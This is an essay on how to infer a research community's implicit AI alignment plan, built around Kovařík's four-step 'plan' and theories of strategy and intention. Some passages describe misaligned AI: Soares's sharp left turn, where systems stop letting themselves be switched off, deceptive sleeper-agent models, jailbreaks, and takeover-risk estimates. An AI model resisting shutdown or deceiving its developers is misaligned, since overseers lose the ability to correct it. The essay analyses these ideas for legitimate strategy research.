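# Descriptive and normative analysis of AI strategy: inferring a research community's implicit plan from its actions

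## One researcher's description of the plan his work fits

Descriptive analysis of strategy means working out which plan a group's actions and beliefs fit, without claiming that the plan is good. Normative analysis means working out which plan the group ought to follow, given a stated goal. The difference matters most when a group has no written plan. Its members still choose projects, and funders still choose which ones to fund. These choices may fit an implicit plan, which is a series of steps that makes sense as a way to reach a goal, even though nobody in the group has stated or adopted the steps.

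Between 2023 and 2026, several observers tried to describe the implicit plan of AI alignment research. One of the more modest attempts came from inside the field. In *My Alignment "Plan"* (2024), Vojta Kovařík asked which plan his own work fitted, then guessed that other people's work might fit it too.

### The field and its terms

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems, including systems more capable than people, act as their developers or users intend. Capabilities researchers try to make AI systems able to do more. For example, teaching a language model to write longer programs is capabilities research, while looking for ways to stop it from deceiving the person who asked for the program is alignment research.

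*Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher, gives typical examples. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Another is scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise a system when it is impractical for people to check its work directly. Such work overlaps with capabilities research, since a model that follows instructions better is also a better product. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff "in some sense" do this everyday kind of alignment work, mostly in the company teams that adjust models after their main training.

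Most head counts use the wider term "AI safety". Stephen McAleese, in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), put the field at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in his 2022 estimate. His technical list includes teams at companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research, university groups, and the British government's AI Security Institute. The true number is probably higher. One critic replied that McAleese had really counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out many academics.

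The field's funding comes from AI companies, governments and philanthropy, above all Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Nobody directs the field as a whole, and direction can be loose even within one company. Arb Research found no public alignment agenda at OpenAI, and its review quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he very rarely gets to have anybody work on anything. According to the same review, safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of the five large companies it profiles.

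### The sharp left turn

A sharp left turn is a sudden, extreme growth in an AI system's capability, after which existing alignment methods may fail. Nate Soares made the argument behind the phrase in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expected that some team would eventually build a system able to master physics, bioengineering and psychology without special training for the tasks that took the most skill, and that the system's good behaviour would break down at the same time.

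Soares argues that many different tasks teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately, because a simple common logic underlies those lessons. Training therefore pushes very different systems towards general competence, but nothing pushes their goals as strongly towards those of their developers. As a result, a system can become competent in situations far from its training while the restraints it learned there lapse. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and it worked through hunger and sexual desire. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and mate for the sake of having descendants.

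Soares also describes a fictional company that trains its systems, inside games, to let certain characters switch them off. The systems also answer moral questions well, so the company concludes that alignment was easy. After the turn, the systems' skills carry over but their willingness to be switched off does not. If he is right, good results on alignment tests before the turn are weak evidence about what happens after it.

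Researchers dispute all of this. Steven Byrnes reviews the dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). Quintin Pope argued that human abilities jumped ahead of other animals' because humans pass on ideas at a far higher rate. He thinks language models already share that advantage, so he sees no reason to expect a second jump. Byrnes answers that transmission is only part of the explanation. People also judge which ideas are coherent, discard the bad ones and build on the rest, and an AI system that could do this without human help might go arbitrarily far beyond existing knowledge. He is mostly pessimistic, though he thinks evolution is a poor comparison. Much of the argument on both sides consists of analogies with human origins, about which reasonable people can easily disagree.

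Kovařík uses the term for a scenario in which an AI's capabilities increase suddenly and extremely, possibly until it is vastly more powerful than anything around it. Unlike Soares, he doesn't include the failure of alignment in the definition. Separately, he is convinced that every current research agenda fails if such a turn occurs.

### What Kovařík asked

Kovařík trained in mathematics and game theory and works on alignment, mostly on what he calls systemic risks. His forum profile, under the name VojtaKovarik, lists the essay's date as 31 January 2024. The essay opens with an "epistemic status", a line in which forum authors tell readers how to take what follows: "Descriptive, rather than normative".

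He uses the label because he has no plan for helping to build beneficial AI that he feels optimistic about, yet he keeps working and has opinions about which projects to take up. He therefore asks which plan his actions and beliefs seem to follow, to the extent that they follow any. That qualification explains why he puts "plan" in quotation marks. He warns that his real beliefs are more nuanced than the version he writes down.

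He numbers the steps from zero, because the opening one is optional:

- Step 0: hope, or assume, that no sharp left turn will happen.
- Step 1: convince everybody to avoid building the kind of AI that could undergo one.
- Step 2: use AI to automate processes that people already trust to be safe.
- Step 3: solve the problems that an automated economy causes.

Someone who takes Step 0 as settled can continue capabilities research until AI reaches roughly human level and then go straight to Step 3, while anyone who does not must go through Steps 1 and 2 before Step 3. Kovařík's own position is an uneasy mixture of the two.

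### Step 0: hope

The evidence for this step is mostly Kovařík's inaction. Looking at his actions "from the outside", he finds that, apart from trying to keep anyone from building dangerous systems, he deals with a sharp left turn only by hoping that somebody else solves the problem and that he lives in a universe where the turn will not come soon.

His beliefs give the hope a little support. A sharp left turn might be impossible, or a long way off in the order in which technologies become available. Or it might arrive when other AI systems are already so capable that a sudden leap would no longer bring a decisive advantage. He finds each of these plausible but thinks it misguided to be confident that no turn will come. In a footnote, he puts the chance of a turn in time to matter at anywhere between 5% and 95%, depending on the day, and above 50% on most days.

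That range shows how much his judgement changes from day to day, and is hardly a forecast. But the last part of it means that on most days he thinks the event he hopes won't happen probably will. Step 0 therefore describes how he acts, but is a poor summary of what he expects.

The hope that somebody else will help is even weaker if Soares is right about the field. In a follow-up to his 2022 essay, Soares went through a variety of current research proposals to explain why he thought the sharp left turn was neglected. Kovařík's view of current agendas is much the same, so he is hoping for help from people whose present methods he expects to fail. He seems aware of this difficulty. In another footnote, he says that one should find out which universe one is in and do one's best there, rather than concentrate on the worlds where one happens to know how to make progress. He gives this as the reason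 his plan has Steps 1 and 2.

### Step 1: persuasion

The evidence here is Kovařík's preference for one kind of research. He has no good ideas for controlling an AI that could undergo a sharp left turn, and knows of no recent work that would make progress on the problem. The research that excites him most demonstrates the dangers of powerful AI in ways that machine-learning researchers, policymakers and the public can understand. He names two examples. *Sleeper Agents* showed, in his summary, that once a model has begun to deceive, no existing alignment technique may be able to stop it. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* showed that language models at the time were very vulnerable to "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

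He infers from this taste in papers how such papers would help. Enough such results might convince most people that humanity probably wouldn't survive powerful AI if it were built soon. He thinks those convinced would have to include a majority of policymakers large enough to change the law more or less as they please, and a majority of the public large enough to let them. He also imagines a majority of AI researchers, but not one so large that companies like Meta would run out of people to employ.

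He expects a change of opinion on that scale to be enough for civilisation to try to avoid building powerful AI. The attempt could still fail if companies evade or ignore the controls, rogue states refuse to join, or international tension tempts governments to defect. The aim is to delay powerful AI until researchers solve alignment for the dangerous kind of system or society becomes robust enough to withstand an AI takeover.

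Part of the field moved towards policy over the following months. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) describes a continuing "AI governance pivot". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a home of technical alignment theory, had become a policy organisation, and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours had moved governance research to the top of its recommendations, above technical safety, which had been first for four years. The shift is consistent with Step 1, but equally consistent with an interest in ordinary regulation, since people can work on AI policy without any view about sharp left turns.

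### Step 2: automating what people already trust

Kovařík expects that no attempt to pause all AI progress would last, even if most people agreed that humanity could not survive powerful AI. A ban would therefore need a list of permitted approaches, and he looks for a principle for choosing them. His candidate is the intuition that if people already carry out a process without AI and trust it to be safe, automating it and doing more of it is probably safe too.

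The pocket calculator is his clearest example. People understand long multiplication and are confident that it won't lead to catastrophe, so a machine that performs it is equally harmless. The same reasoning covers older AI programs in which a researcher studied a problem, worked out a method and wrote it down as an algorithm. It also covers "cognitive emulation", an agenda of the company Conjecture, and, if one already trusts democracy, tools such as Polis that make it easier for citizens to comment on policy proposals.

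Reinforcement learning fails the test because the developer writes down a formal stand-in for a goal and lets the system search openly for plans that score well against it. Someone can trust the training procedure and the calculation without having reason to trust every action the system could choose. The same is true of any search through a broad enough set of plans, which is the "strong optimisation" that the essay's full title advises against. Neural networks also fail, but Kovařík uses them to show that the principle is easy to misapply. A careless reading would count every neural network as safe, because a neural network is matrix multiplication and everybody trusts matrix multiplication.

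He cites none of his own actions in support of Step 2, only a forecast about pauses and an intuition that he says he does not think is completely right. The step also does not match what AI companies do. He concedes that it looks much slower and more expensive than building ever larger models and turning them into agents, and the companies have gone further in the direction he would exclude. OpenAI's o1 model, as Byrnes understands it, probably learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. Someone who holds the other beliefs might reasonably hope for Step 2, but there is very little evidence that it describes what he or the industry does.

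### Step 3: the automated economy

If the earlier steps succeed, Kovařík thinks that automating trusted processes would still, in time, automate most of the economy, which could end poverty and greatly speed up science. It would also leave unsolved problems, some of which the earlier step creates. The line between safe and unsafe automation is vague, so society would need to be cautious and perhaps ready to undo automation that proved dangerous. The scale of a process also affects whether it is safe. Before social media existed, nothing seemed wrong with people exchanging messages and sharing news, so by the rule of Step 2 it should have been safe to build platforms that let them do so more efficiently.

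Kovařík's larger worry is competition, where selection pressure can force people to sacrifice, one after another, most of the things they value. He calls this process "Moloch", a name he borrows from the writer Scott Alexander. People can resist it by coordinating, but he says this is a problem "we have essentially not even begun to study", and automation might strengthen the pressure and shorten the time left. Widespread automation might also cause humanity to lose control of its future.

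He credits Jan Kulveit with a further point about why the economy might turn against people when it has, arguably, mostly served them so far. A company that pays less than its workers can live on loses them to companies that offer better conditions. The belief that jumping off cliffs is fun kills many of those who adopt it, so it loses out to the belief that cliffs are dangerous. Both the company and the belief depend on people, so harming people puts them at a disadvantage. Once machines do most of the work, that disadvantage can disappear. One commenter objected that Walmart pays so little that many of its employees depend on welfare. If so, the economy was never well aligned with human interests, which weakens the claim that it has mostly served people so far but doesn't affect the warning that automation could turn it against them.

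Kovařík infers this step from his beliefs about what would remain to be done. He adds that all these problems sound capable of causing human extinction, that one can tell such a story about most problems, and that "perhaps we can wing it". The joke is probably the most accurate part of the description, since solving whatever is left over is not a definite last step.

### Who else might hold the plan

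Kovařík wrote the essay mainly because he suspects that many other people are counting on a similar plan, though he expects they came to it in different ways. An alignment researcher may hold the plan knowingly, having thought about the sharp left turn, found no answer to it, and carried on with the remaining work for want of a better idea. A capabilities researcher may hold it unknowingly, because of background assumptions and because they have never considered the subject. Anyone who works towards human-level AI and expects to deal with the consequences as they come is in effect following the short route from Step 0 to Step 3, whether or not they have ever thought about a sharp left turn.

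He does not think the plan is good. He publishes it because he has no better one and sees describing it explicitly as the first step towards improving it. People who share the plan could then discuss how it might fail, which is hard while it stays unspoken. He is also curious to hear from people who have a different plan.

The description rests on Kovařík's introspection. He chose which of his actions and beliefs to count, simplified them for brevity, and had nobody to check the result against his conduct. The description also dates from early 2024. Most of the essays that VojtaKovarik published in the summer of 2026 are about how to evaluate AI systems, and one proposes infrastructure for trading with partly misaligned ones. Neither subject obviously fits any of the four steps. The claim about other researchers has even less support. He offers it only as a suspicion, names nobody who holds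 the plan, and lists how many people hold it as an open question.

The essay drew nine comments. One reader proposed sandboxed testing, better evaluations and international treaties. Kovařík replied that these were mostly beside the point, since he had asked how to improve things like Steps 1 and 2, not alignment in general. Another reader agreed that he had laid out the plan many people follow without stating it, and thought it unlikely to succeed. This reader also wondered how many alignment researchers would accept it as roughly their own, but nobody in the thread gave an estimate.

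## When a pattern of behaviour counts as a plan

Kovařík found a four-step plan in his own conduct, although he had never adopted it. Whether he has that plan or only acts as though he did depends on what counts as a plan. Management scholars use "strategy" loosely, for almost any consistent behaviour. Some philosophers of action use "plan" more strictly, so that a person has a plan only if it shapes their later decisions. A research field can easily have a strategy in the loose sense without having a plan in the strict sense.

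### Strategy as a pattern

In *Patterns in Strategy Formation* (1978), the management scholar Henry Mintzberg defined strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions". He objected to the usual idea that a strategy is a deliberate plan made before any particular decision. By his definition, a firm that keeps buying its suppliers has a strategy of buying suppliers, even if it negotiated each purchase separately and no executive ever proposed the policy. This allowed Mintzberg to study what organisations such as Volkswagen had done without first establishing what they meant to do.

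He then sorted strategies by how well people's actions match their intentions. An intended strategy is one that people set out to follow. It is deliberate if they carry it out and unrealised if they don't. The realised strategy is the pattern in what they actually did, and it is emergent if it arose without anyone intending it or despite other intentions.

Suppose a research institute sets out to prove theorems about safe AI systems. Its staff find that experiments on language models are easier to publish, and after five years they have produced little else. The theorem programme is an unrealised strategy and the experimental programme is an emergent one. If the director had wanted the experiments from the start, they would be a deliberate strategy, but an outsider who saw only the list of publications could not tell the difference.

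Mintzberg later dropped the word "decisions" from the definition, and in *Tracking Strategies* realised strategy is a pattern in a stream of actions. He had come to think that a "decision" is a construct, as he and James Waters argued in an article on whether decision gets in the way. The change suits research fields well. Someone who joined an interpretability team because it had a vacancy has acted, but may never have made a decision about strategy.

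Mintzberg warned in "Five Ps for Strategy" (1987), an article on the different meanings of "strategy", that journalists and managers who notice a consistent pattern in a company's behaviour often assume the company intended it, when it may not have. The warning applies with more force to a research field, because a company at least has executives who could have formed the intention.

The level of detail also affects what an observer finds. Mintzberg and Janet Rose studied McGill's strategy over the period 1829 to 1980. Mintzberg's summary, on McGill University's *Henry Mintzberg* page, is that strategy there "never changed on the broad level and never stayed put in its details". Something similar may be true of alignment research. "Make advanced AI safe" covers nearly everything in the field but is too vague to be a plan, while a list of this year's projects is too detailed and may be out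 of date next year. A useful written account of an implicit plan has to fall somewhere in between.

### Strategies in a field without a head

Real strategies are rarely wholly deliberate or wholly emergent. Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, treat these as two ends of a continuum. A perfectly deliberate strategy would require precise intentions, shared by practically everyone in the organisation, and no interference from outside events, while a perfectly emergent one would require consistent action with no intention behind it. They place eight types between the two, listed here from the most deliberate to the most emergent.

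| Type | What produces the pattern |
|---|---|
| Planned | Leaders state precise intentions and enforce them with formal controls |
| Entrepreneurial | One leader pursues a personal vision and can change it |
| Ideological | Members share a vision and hold one another to it |
| Umbrella | Leaders set limits or broad targets, and others act freely within them |
| Process | Leaders choose the people and the procedures, and leave the content to others |
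| Unconnected | A person or unit with loose ties to the rest follows its own course |
| Consensus | Members adjust to one another until they converge, without a common intention |
| Imposed | Outside forces dictate the pattern or leave little choice |

Planned and entrepreneurial strategies need a leader with authority over the whole group, so they can describe a single AI company but not the alignment field. An ideological strategy looks more plausible for the field because many researchers share a worry about powerful AI, but it also requires them to share a vision of what to do about it. People who disagree about whether a sharp left turn is coming usually disagree about what to do as well.

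Consensus best describes how research topics spread. Someone shows that a method gives interesting results, others try it, new students learn it from them, and within a few years it is a normal thing to work on. This can happen even if nobody wanted the field to move in that direction.

The unconnected type describes people like Kovařík, who works mostly on problems he chose himself. His course may be deliberate for him and still emergent for the field, because no common intention produced it. Even if he came to follow his four steps on purpose, that would be weak evidence that the field does.

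A foundation that pays for fellowships, chooses the fellows and lets them pick their own projects has a process strategy. If it prefers applicants who can run experiments, the field will drift towards experimental work, even though the foundation never asked for any particular experiment. A funder that refuses a whole class of proposals has something closer to an umbrella strategy, at least for the people who depend on its money. Company managers can also set an umbrella strategy by telling a safety team to work on the company's current models and leaving the rest to the team. Part of the pattern is imposed, since researchers outside the companies can study only the models they can access.

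The field's realised strategy probably comes from consensus among researchers, within boundaries that funders and companies set. To the extent that it comes from consensus, there may be nobody who ever had the plan in mind. But a few people at the funders may well have had a plan for the parts they shaped, and the researchers they pay may never have seen it.

### Plans as commitments

Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University, starts from what plans do for the person who has them. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he gives two reasons why people form intentions about the future instead of waiting to decide at the time. Thinking takes time, so it helps to settle some questions in advance. People also need to coordinate, both with others and with their own later activities.

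A plan is a commitment that sets problems, rules out options and normally leads to action. His example is a plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan leaves out most of the details, but it already gives him a problem to solve, which is how to reach the airport. It also has to be consistent with his other plans. He has arranged to meet an old friend in the afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine, so he only needs to compare a cab with the bus. When the time comes, he will normally try to leave.

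Plans must also be fairly stable, since a plan that one reconsiders every hour saves no thought. Bratman imagines that he has decided to go to the theatre and finds on arrival that tickets cost more than he expected. He might have chosen a concert if he had known. It can still be reasonable to buy the ticket without reconsidering, because reconsidering takes time and effort. But he has to reconsider if he comes to believe that he can't carry out the plan, because he can't rationally intend to do something he believes he can't do.

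With two computer scientists, Bratman turned this account into a design for an artificial reasoner. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) separates the plans an agent has adopted from a "plan library" of recipes, which are the agent's beliefs about which actions would achieve which results. The paper reserves the word "plan" for what the agent has adopted. For example, a person can know how to get to Paris by train without planning to go there.

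By that standard, a reconstruction of an implicit plan is only a recipe, a list of steps that would lead to a goal if they worked. It may closely match what people do, but it becomes their plan only when they start to reason from it. For example, someone who merely finds Kovařík's Step 2 sensible might still accept work on systems that learn by open-ended search, while someone who had adopted the step would turn it down because it is incompatible with automating only what people already trust.

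Bratman's account is about individuals, and a research field does not deliberate as an individual does. It has no single set of beliefs, and the majority views of its members on related questions can contradict one another. The strict sense can still apply loosely to a group if enough of its members, or of those who allocate its money, treat the same steps as settled and use them to decide what to do next, so having a plan is a matter of degree.

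### What people profess and what governs them

People are often wrong about their own plans. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how professionals learn, made this the central idea of *Theory in Practice* (1974). When people are asked how they would act in a certain situation, they give what Argyris and Schön call their "espoused theory". Their "theory-in-use" governs what they actually do, and it may differ from the espoused theory without their knowing. An observer has to work it out from their behaviour.

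Suppose the head of a laboratory says that a project is meant to test whether a safety method works. The first results are bad and she extends the project, then does so again after a second set of bad results. Her espoused theory is that evidence decides which projects continue, but her theory-in-use may be that projects continue as long as the team can get funding.

An espoused theory is close to a stated plan, the plan that a person or organisation says it is following. A theory-in-use is more than an implicit plan, because it has to produce the behaviour, while an implicit plan only has to make sense of it. Argyris and Schön therefore allow that people can be guided by a plan they would deny having, which Bratman's examples of travellers and theatregoers do not illustrate.

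Kovařík's description of his own conduct could itself be a second espoused theory, one that happens to be less flattering than the usual kind.

### A shared belief without a shared goal

A group can behave consistently merely because its members expect the same thing. If a hundred researchers became convinced that AI systems will do most research within five years, one might start a company, another might hurry to finish a book, and a third might begin to study how to supervise automated researchers. Even without a common goal, they might all avoid long projects and learn to use the newest models. An observer could easily infer a plan to finish the important work before automation arrives and then hand over the rest.

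The hundred researchers have a realised strategy in Mintzberg's sense, because their actions form a pattern. It is closest to the imposed type, since each of them is responding separately to the same expected event. They have no plan as a group in Bratman's sense, because they have no common goal that they need to find means to achieve.

A group has a plan only if some of its members would treat the failure of the plan's assumptions as a problem for a goal they share, and look for another way to reach it. It is not enough that the group's behaviour depends on those assumptions being true. In this case, if good evidence appeared that automation was thirty years away, nearly all of the hundred would change what they were doing. The book would get longer and the company might close, but each person would be adapting his or her own affairs to the news rather than repairing a joint plan.

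Many alignment researchers share beliefs about how soon powerful AI will arrive. Those beliefs could explain much of the similarity in their behaviour, even if they have no plan for what to do when it arrives.

### Researchers who adjust to one another

Scientists often produce an ordered result without anyone directing them. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described how in *The Republic of Science* (1962) by comparing them to people putting together a large jigsaw puzzle. Each person watches the completed part, looks for a place where a new piece might fit, and adds it. The others then adjust to the change. The result is "unpremeditated by any of those who bring it about".

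Polanyi thought this worked better than central direction. If one person told every helper what to do, the group would be only as effective as that person. And in science, nobody knows what the finished picture will look like, so cooperation can only advance a step at a time. He argued that it advances best when the person most competent to judge each step decides on it.

This is very nearly, if not exactly, a consensus strategy in Mintzberg and Waters's terms. The helpers share the aim of completing the puzzle, and each has small plans in Bratman's strict sense, but they have no common sequence of steps. A historian could write one down afterwards, and it might look like a sensible route to the final discovery, even though the scientists had not been following it.

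The difference shows when something fails. Suppose a promising way to supervise very capable AI systems turns out not to work. In a field of the kind Polanyi describes, the researchers who worked on it will move to wherever they now see the best opening, which might be a better way to supervise such systems or might equally be a question about how language models store facts. Both moves are good responses to the state of the puzzle, but only the first would replace the missing step in a plan that depends on supervision.

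In most sciences this hardly matters, because a gap can stay open for decades. It matters more in alignment research if the work has to be finished before someone builds a dangerous system. Polanyi argued that independent researchers make the best use of what they know, but even if he was right, they might not fill a given gap in time.

His picture may also be out of date. CHELPS, a research centre at the Education University of Hong Kong, argues that scholars no longer control the choice of research problems. Research has become so expensive that governments pay for much of it and want to influence its direction. To the extent that this is true of alignment, the pattern comes less from researchers adjusting to one another than from their funders' process strategies, and the funders would be the people to ask about a plan.

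### Power as a step or a by-product

An observer can also describe what a group's behaviour tends to bring about without making claims about its intentions. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, did this in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He claimed that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to take actions which significantly increase its power. His examples include raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, recruiting students, and giving preference in jobs and grants to people who worry about AI risk.

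Ngo says this does not imply that anyone in the community is selfish or power-hungry, or even that the strategies are mistaken. He suggests that the community might seek power more than most advocacy groups do because it cares more about consequences and effectiveness, feels more urgency and responsibility, and focuses more on elites with similar motives. He calls these descriptions rather than judgements.

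Ngo's comparison with other groups is the weakest part of his argument, because he gives no measurements. One reader asked whether the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society had sought power any less than the people concerned about AI risk. Ngo replied that his claim covered only "most" advocacy groups and that he was not certain of it. Others doubted that the people concerned about AI risk form a single community. But raising money and placing people in government clearly tend to increase a group's influence.

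Two cases from Bratman (1987), reprinted in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, help answer whether the community has a plan to gain power. Terror Bomber bombs a school in order to kill the children and terrify the enemy's population. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will also kill the children in the school next door. He has worried about their deaths and decided that the attack is worth it. Both men expect to kill the children, but the deaths are a step in Terror Bomber's plan and only a side effect of Strategic Bomber's.

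One way to tell an intended effect from a merely foreseen one is to ask whether the action would fail without it. *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* describes a terrorist who plants a bomb only to damage property. She may be sure that somebody will die, but her action "will not have failed if no one dies". Terror Bomber, by contrast, would have a problem if the school were empty, and might have to find another target.

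The same question applies to Ngo's examples. Suppose an organisation runs courses for students, and the graduates do good research but feel no loyalty to the organisation. The courses have worked if the aim was to get more safety research done. If the organisation wanted allies in government, they haven't, and it will have to try something else. The courses may increase the organisation's power in both cases, and the two cases look alike from outside until the courses fail to produce that power.

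The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that the bombers' story leaves out too much of their psychology. If both men believe that killing children would weaken the enemy, the story doesn't explain why only one of them sets out to do it. If their beliefs differ, Strategic Bomber might have bombed the school himself had he thought it would work. Likewise, safety organisations that now gain influence as a by-product might pursue it directly if they concluded that nothing else would succeed. At least one reader of Ngo's post had already concluded this, and argued that the community would need something much closer to having its own people in power.

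The difference between a means and a by-product matters less for Ngo's purpose. His main concern is that the wider world resists groups that appear to be gaining power, whatever their stated reasons, because outsiders cannot easily tell which reasons to believe. The pattern of behaviour is enough to predict that resistance, but predicting what the community will do when its influence falls requires knowing whether influence was part of the plan.

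### Following a plan and fitting one

All of these cases depend on what people would do if something went wrong. This suggests that a group follows a plan, rather than merely fitting one, to the extent that its behaviour would change if evidence showed that one of the plan's steps fails.

The change must be a response to learning that a means will not work. As Bratman and colleagues describe it, this leaves a gap in the agent's larger plan, and the agent starts looking for another means to the same end. A group might also revise the later steps or give up the goal. A change made for an unrelated reason doesn't count, for instance if a grant ran out in the same month.

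The test also doesn't require a group to react to every piece of bad news. An agent that reconsiders its plans at every surprise gets little use from them, though one that never reconsiders will miss important changes. Researchers who continue after a single failed experiment may still be following their plan. Continuing suggests that they aren't only if they have heard evidence strong enough to convince them that the step fails. Stubborn people are a harder case, because someone may be fully committed to a plan and refuse to accept any evidence against it. The test will then understate how far he is following it.

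The test can be applied to Kovařík's Step 1, which is to persuade people through research that demonstrates the dangers of AI. Suppose several careful studies found that such demonstrations persuade almost nobody. If he were following Step 1, he would lose interest in the demonstrations or look for a better way to persuade people, but if he mainly likes them because they are good papers, he would go on as before. We can't tell from his essay which he would do, and he may not know himself.

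Step 0, the hope that no sharp left turn will happen, does worse. Proof that a turn was coming would give Kovařík more reason to pursue Step 1, but the rest of his work might stay much the same. The case is clearer for capabilities researchers who are unknowingly on the short route from Step 0 to Step 3. If they believed the proof and still went back to the same work, they were not relying on Step 0, and the route describes their behaviour but doesn't guide it.

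Whether a pattern of behaviour counts as a plan can change over time, because a group can adopt a plan after somebody describes it. Mintzberg, in *Need a strategy?*, compares strategies to weeds that come up in a garden unplanted. Once managers notice that one is useful, they can cultivate it, and the emergent strategy becomes deliberate. Researchers who read an account of their implicit plan could likewise adopt it deliberately or decide to abandon it.

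## Describing a plan and recommending one

An accurate description of a group's implicit plan does not settle whether the group should follow it. The claims "alignment researchers are counting on AI systems to finish their research" and "alignment researchers should count on AI systems to finish their research" concern the same steps, but they need different evidence, and people tend to make different mistakes about each.

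### What would refute each claim

A descriptive claim is about which plan fits a group's actions and beliefs, so evidence about the group can refute it. For example, the claim that a group plans to get help from automated researchers is wrong if its members spend most of their time on methods an automated researcher could never use and say they expect no help from one, however sensible the plan might be. The typical mistake is to find some steps of a plan in a group's behaviour and then add another because the plan would be silly without it, which describes the plan a reasonable group would have had instead of the one the evidence supports.

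A normative claim is about which plan the group should follow to reach a given goal. A critic has to show that the plan would not reach the goal, that another available plan would reach it more reliably or with fewer resources, or that the goal isn't worth pursuing. Showing that the researchers are doing something else is not enough. The typical mistake in making normative claims is to recommend something that nobody in the audience can do, for instance by assuming that every AI company will cooperate.

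Confusing the two claims causes practical problems. Readers may believe that the leading people in the field have approved a plan that a paper only describes. They may also believe that somebody is already carrying out a plan that a paper only recommends, and that it needs no help.

### Ideal agents and real people

In 1988, the decision theorists David Bell, Howard Raiffa and Amos Tversky distinguished descriptive work on how people choose, normative work on how ideally rational agents would choose, and prescriptive work on what advice helps real people choose better. They judged descriptive theories by their fit with observed choices, normative theories by the soundness of their principles, and prescriptive theories by their usefulness.

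Surgeons sometimes leave a sponge inside a patient, so they should count the sponges before they close the wound. An ideal surgeon with a perfect memory would not need this rule, but it is good prescriptive advice because real surgeons are not ideal agents.

Normative analysis in the broad sense includes both ideal standards and practical advice, which can differ greatly in AI strategy. A perfectly coordinated humanity would probably not build superintelligence in a race. But a safety researcher at a company that is already racing can't make that choice, and may need to know which tests to run on a dangerous model next month, so the best advice for her could be part of a plan that no ideal agent would consider.

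The most detailed recommendation so far lies somewhere between the two. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (published on 9 July 2026, according to Timewell's summary) is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The course it recommends is called Plan A. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), America makes only good choices in the story, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when that benefits them. The scenario therefore combines something like an ideal standard for one country with an attempt to predict how the others would respond.

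### Forecasts

A forecast differs from both a description of a plan and a recommendation of one, but forecasts are sometimes called descriptive. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), by the team behind AI 2040, calls the earlier scenario AI 2027 "a descriptive forecast" and the project that followed "prescriptive". "Descriptive" there means only that the team was not recommending the events in the story. A description of an implicit plan covers what people are relying on now, even if it won't happen. Kovařík, who labelled his own essay descriptive, hopes there will be no sharp left turn but on most days expects one. That hope belongs in a description of his plan, even though his forecast would usually contradict it.

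AI Futures Project calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction", and its authors think it is unlikely to happen. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the team gives Plan A or something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo also cites a chance of about 15% that total catastrophe follows even if it does happen. Together, these figures give a chance of roughly 4% to 17% that the world follows the plan and avoids total catastrophe. Overall, he thinks people will not solve the alignment problem in time.

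Kokotajlo can, without contradicting himself, recommend a plan, expect governments to ignore it, and worry that it would fail if they adopted it. How much the low chance of adoption matters depends on who is taking the advice. A president who could adopt Plan A has little use for an estimate of how likely presidents are to adopt it, but an engineer deciding whether to build inspection devices for the treaty should care a great deal, because the devices may be useless without a treaty.

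Recommendations also depend on forecasts. Plan A doesn't recommend the longest possible delay, even though it treats alignment as very hard, and Astral Codex Ten sets out the reasons. Arms agreements tend to collapse, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Inspectors could account for perhaps 98.5% of existing AI chips, and by Plan A's calculation, a secret project using the rest would need somewhat more than a decade to become dangerous. Better chips and algorithms would make such projects steadily easier to hide. Someone who shares Plan A's goal but expects treaties to last fifty years should recommend a slower plan.

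### What a recommendation needs

An observer can describe a plan without approving of its goal or knowing of any better plan. Someone who recommends a plan has to choose a goal, compare the plan with feasible alternatives, and estimate what it would require and how likely it is to work.

The choice of goal came up when a newcomer to AI safety with a background in business strategy proposed that the field maintain one comprehensive, high-level plan in a central place and replace it whenever somebody produced a better one. The newcomer had asked roughly thirty people at a conference what the field's overall plan was, and found no agreement. Under the proposal, researchers could check their work by asking whether AI would be safe if their project succeeded completely. If Redwood Research invented a way to control even misaligned superintelligent systems, the answer would still be no, because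 somebody would have to make every developer use it.

That check depends on what counts as safe. The newcomer suggested, without much confidence in the number, reducing the risk of extinction from AI to 1 in 14 million per century, based on the rate of fatal airline crashes. No plan under discussion comes close to that target, so it cannot help anyone choose among them. AI 2040 aims lower, with the subtitle "The least bad plan we currently know of".

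Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, proposed a set of alternative plans in 2025. *The current bottleneck is political will* summarises them as a scale of how hard the world is trying. Plan D roughly fits today's world, where perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. Plan A involves a slowdown and a strong international agreement with real enforcement, and Plans B and C fall in between. Greenblatt tentatively estimates the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A.

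Each lettered plan is a recommendation for a particular level of political will. Most readers have to take that level as given, and nobody can simply choose Plan A. The 38-point difference is therefore not the benefit of any decision a researcher or funder could make.

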